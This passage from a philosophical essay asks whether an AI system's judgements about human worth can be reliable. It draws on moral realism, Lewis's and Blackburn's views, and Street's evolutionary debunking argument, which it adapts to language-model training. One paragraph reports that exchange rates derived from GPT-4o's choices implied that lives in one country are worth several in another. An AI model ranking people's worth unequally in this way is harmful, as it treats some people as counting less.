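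Williams's argument gives the hospital a reason to reject a system that makes patients earn their place by showing approved characteristics. It gives less support to the claim that all human beings count equally. Williams compared concern for humanity to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group, and acknowledged that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. If loyalty can justify putting humans first, we need a further argument against putting our own nation first.

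### What reliability would mean

A judge is reliable in Goldman's sense if most of the beliefs it forms are true. Whether a judge of people's worth is reliable therefore depends on what makes claims about worth true, and philosophers disagree about that.

Moral realists, as Street defines them, think that some claims about value are true independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. A system would be reliable about worth if its judgements usually matched these truths. In principle it could do this without contact with the people it judges, just as someone can be good at mathematics without leaving her room. Contact would matter only because it can reveal morally relevant facts, such as whether the nurse took the morphine because she was in pain. But a tester could check the system's answers only against other moral judgements, which is McGrath's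 problem.

David Lewis tied value more closely to people's responses in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Roughly, he held that something is valuable if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. If his theory extends to the worth of persons, acquaintance with them matters a great deal, because people who have never vividly imagined a nurse's life are badly placed to value it. This acquaintance can be imaginative, so a diary or novel might provide some of it.

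The system could be reliable by predicting what people would value under Lewis's conditions, without valuing anything itself. Researchers could test a small part of this by asking volunteers how much weight a stranger's interests deserve, having them exchange letters with the stranger for a month, and then asking again. A system that predicted the second set of answers from the first would have learned something relevant. But a month of letters falls far short of the fullest possible imagination that Lewis requires, and he allowed that different people might end up valuing different things.

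Ben-Moshe distinguishes theories in which the responses of suitably placed people make something right from theories in which those responses are only evidence that it is right. A realist, who holds the latter kind of theory, could accept that the volunteers' second answers in the same experiment were better informed and still think them wrong.

Expressivists, such as A. J. Ayer and Simon Blackburn, think that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. On their view, when the manager says that the nurse counts as much as anyone, the manager expresses a commitment to treat the nurse that way. Blackburn still accepts words such as "true" and "reliable" in ethics, but he thinks that calling a moral judge reliable partly means endorsing how that judge forms attitudes.

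If an AI system has no attitudes, an expressivist would say that it makes no judgements about worth, however confident its sentences sound. If it does have attitudes, whether contact with the people it judges matters depends on which attitudes we are prepared to endorse. Someone might reasonably refuse to endorse its attitudes towards nurses if no nurse has had a chance to challenge them.

### Training and moral truth

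An argument about evolution gives moral realists a further reason to doubt AI judgements of worth. Street argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, mainly by shaping more basic tendencies to feel that something is called for. For example, people almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If we had evolved more like lions, we might see nothing wrong with a male killing offspring that aren't his. She presents her argument as conditional because the evolutionary account is partly speculative.

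Realists then face a dilemma. The first possibility is that evolution has nothing to do with moral truth. In that case, trusting the judgements it produced would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because people can test their moral judgements only against other moral judgements, and evolution has influenced those too.

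Street thinks it is bad science to claim that evolution led our ancestors towards moral truth because recognising it helped them survive. The tendency to return favours helped our ancestors because it made them cooperate, whether or not anyone really has a moral reason to return a favour. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require independent moral truths.

Her argument can be adapted to a language model:

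1. Training produced the model's judgements about worth.
2. Pre-training rewards predicting text, and post-training rewards answers that raters or automated systems prefer. Neither reward depends directly on whether a judgement about worth is true.
3. If the process that shaped a set of judgements has no connection with the truth, it would be a coincidence if most of them were true.
4. Checking the judgements against one another doesn't remove the problem.
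5. So, unless someone can show a connection between training and moral truth, we have no good reason to trust the model's judgements about worth.

The third and fourth steps are Street's. The first two apply her argument to AI, and the conclusion is no better supported than those two steps.

One objection to the second step is that models learn from people, so if people judge worth well, training indirectly connects models to moral truth. A rater may also prefer an answer because she correctly sees that it is right. How much this helps depends on how often people are right, which nobody knows. Suppose their yes-or-no judgements about worth are right 80% of the time, and a model reproduces them 90% of the time, with copying errors unrelated to people's mistakes. The model will be right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If people are right only half the time, the model will be too, however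 well it copies them.

Realists have two main ways to defend human judgement, and either could also support a model's judgements. One is to accept that evolution tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to this idea are flawed. If he is right, people's judgements deserve some trust, and a model that copied them well would deserve part of that trust.

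The other is the third-factor reply, which David Enoch developed in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010). He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, because evolution favoured creatures that valued whatever helped them survive, their values would be roughly right, even though evolution never responded to moral truth. The goodness of survival is the third factor, and it explains why the values and the truth agree.

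A similar defence of training might assume that it is good for people to live together peacefully. Most writers have to live with others, so their texts often condemn cruelty and praise fairness. A model that learned from these texts would then get some moral questions right for a reason, not by luck.

Critics object that a third-factor reply assumes a moral truth in order to defend moral beliefs. Enoch can answer that we also have to rely on our senses when we explain why they are reliable. But the defence is too easy if a developer can choose any starting assumption. The developer of a model trained on a slave society's texts could assume that obedience to masters is good and conclude that the model's moral judgements are reliable. Someone would have to defend the starting assumption on other grounds.

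Even a successful third-factor reply would support only fairly general judgements. If survival and peace are good, a model may be right that saving lives is better than ending them. But the exchange rates calculated from GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in one country is worth several in another, and neither assumption gives any reason to think so. The debunking argument is therefore most damaging when a model ranks people against one another.

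This problem also affects human judges. A manager's readiness to save her own child before two strangers looks like what evolution would produce. Her belief that strangers count equally is harder to explain by evolution, and in 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that this makes impartial concern less vulnerable to debunking. But she may have learned that belief from her culture, and cultural influences may not track moral truth any better than evolution does.

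*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common objection to Street's argument, that it would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. If evolution shaped our sense of what counts as evidence, we might have to accept that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes too, which many people find absurd. Some realists, most prominently T. M. Scanlon, respond instead that moral truths don't have to be part of the world that science describes. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), Scanlon's view avoids the original dilemma but faces a new version of it.

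Street's own solution is to give up realism. If what is valuable depends on the attitudes people hold or would hold after reflection, there is no independent moral truth that our evolved attitudes could fail to match. Training on human text would then be relevant to judging a person's worth, because the text is evidence of those attitudes. But the developer would have to decide whose attitudes count, and the model would have to infer what those people would conclude after reflection, which most of them have never written down.
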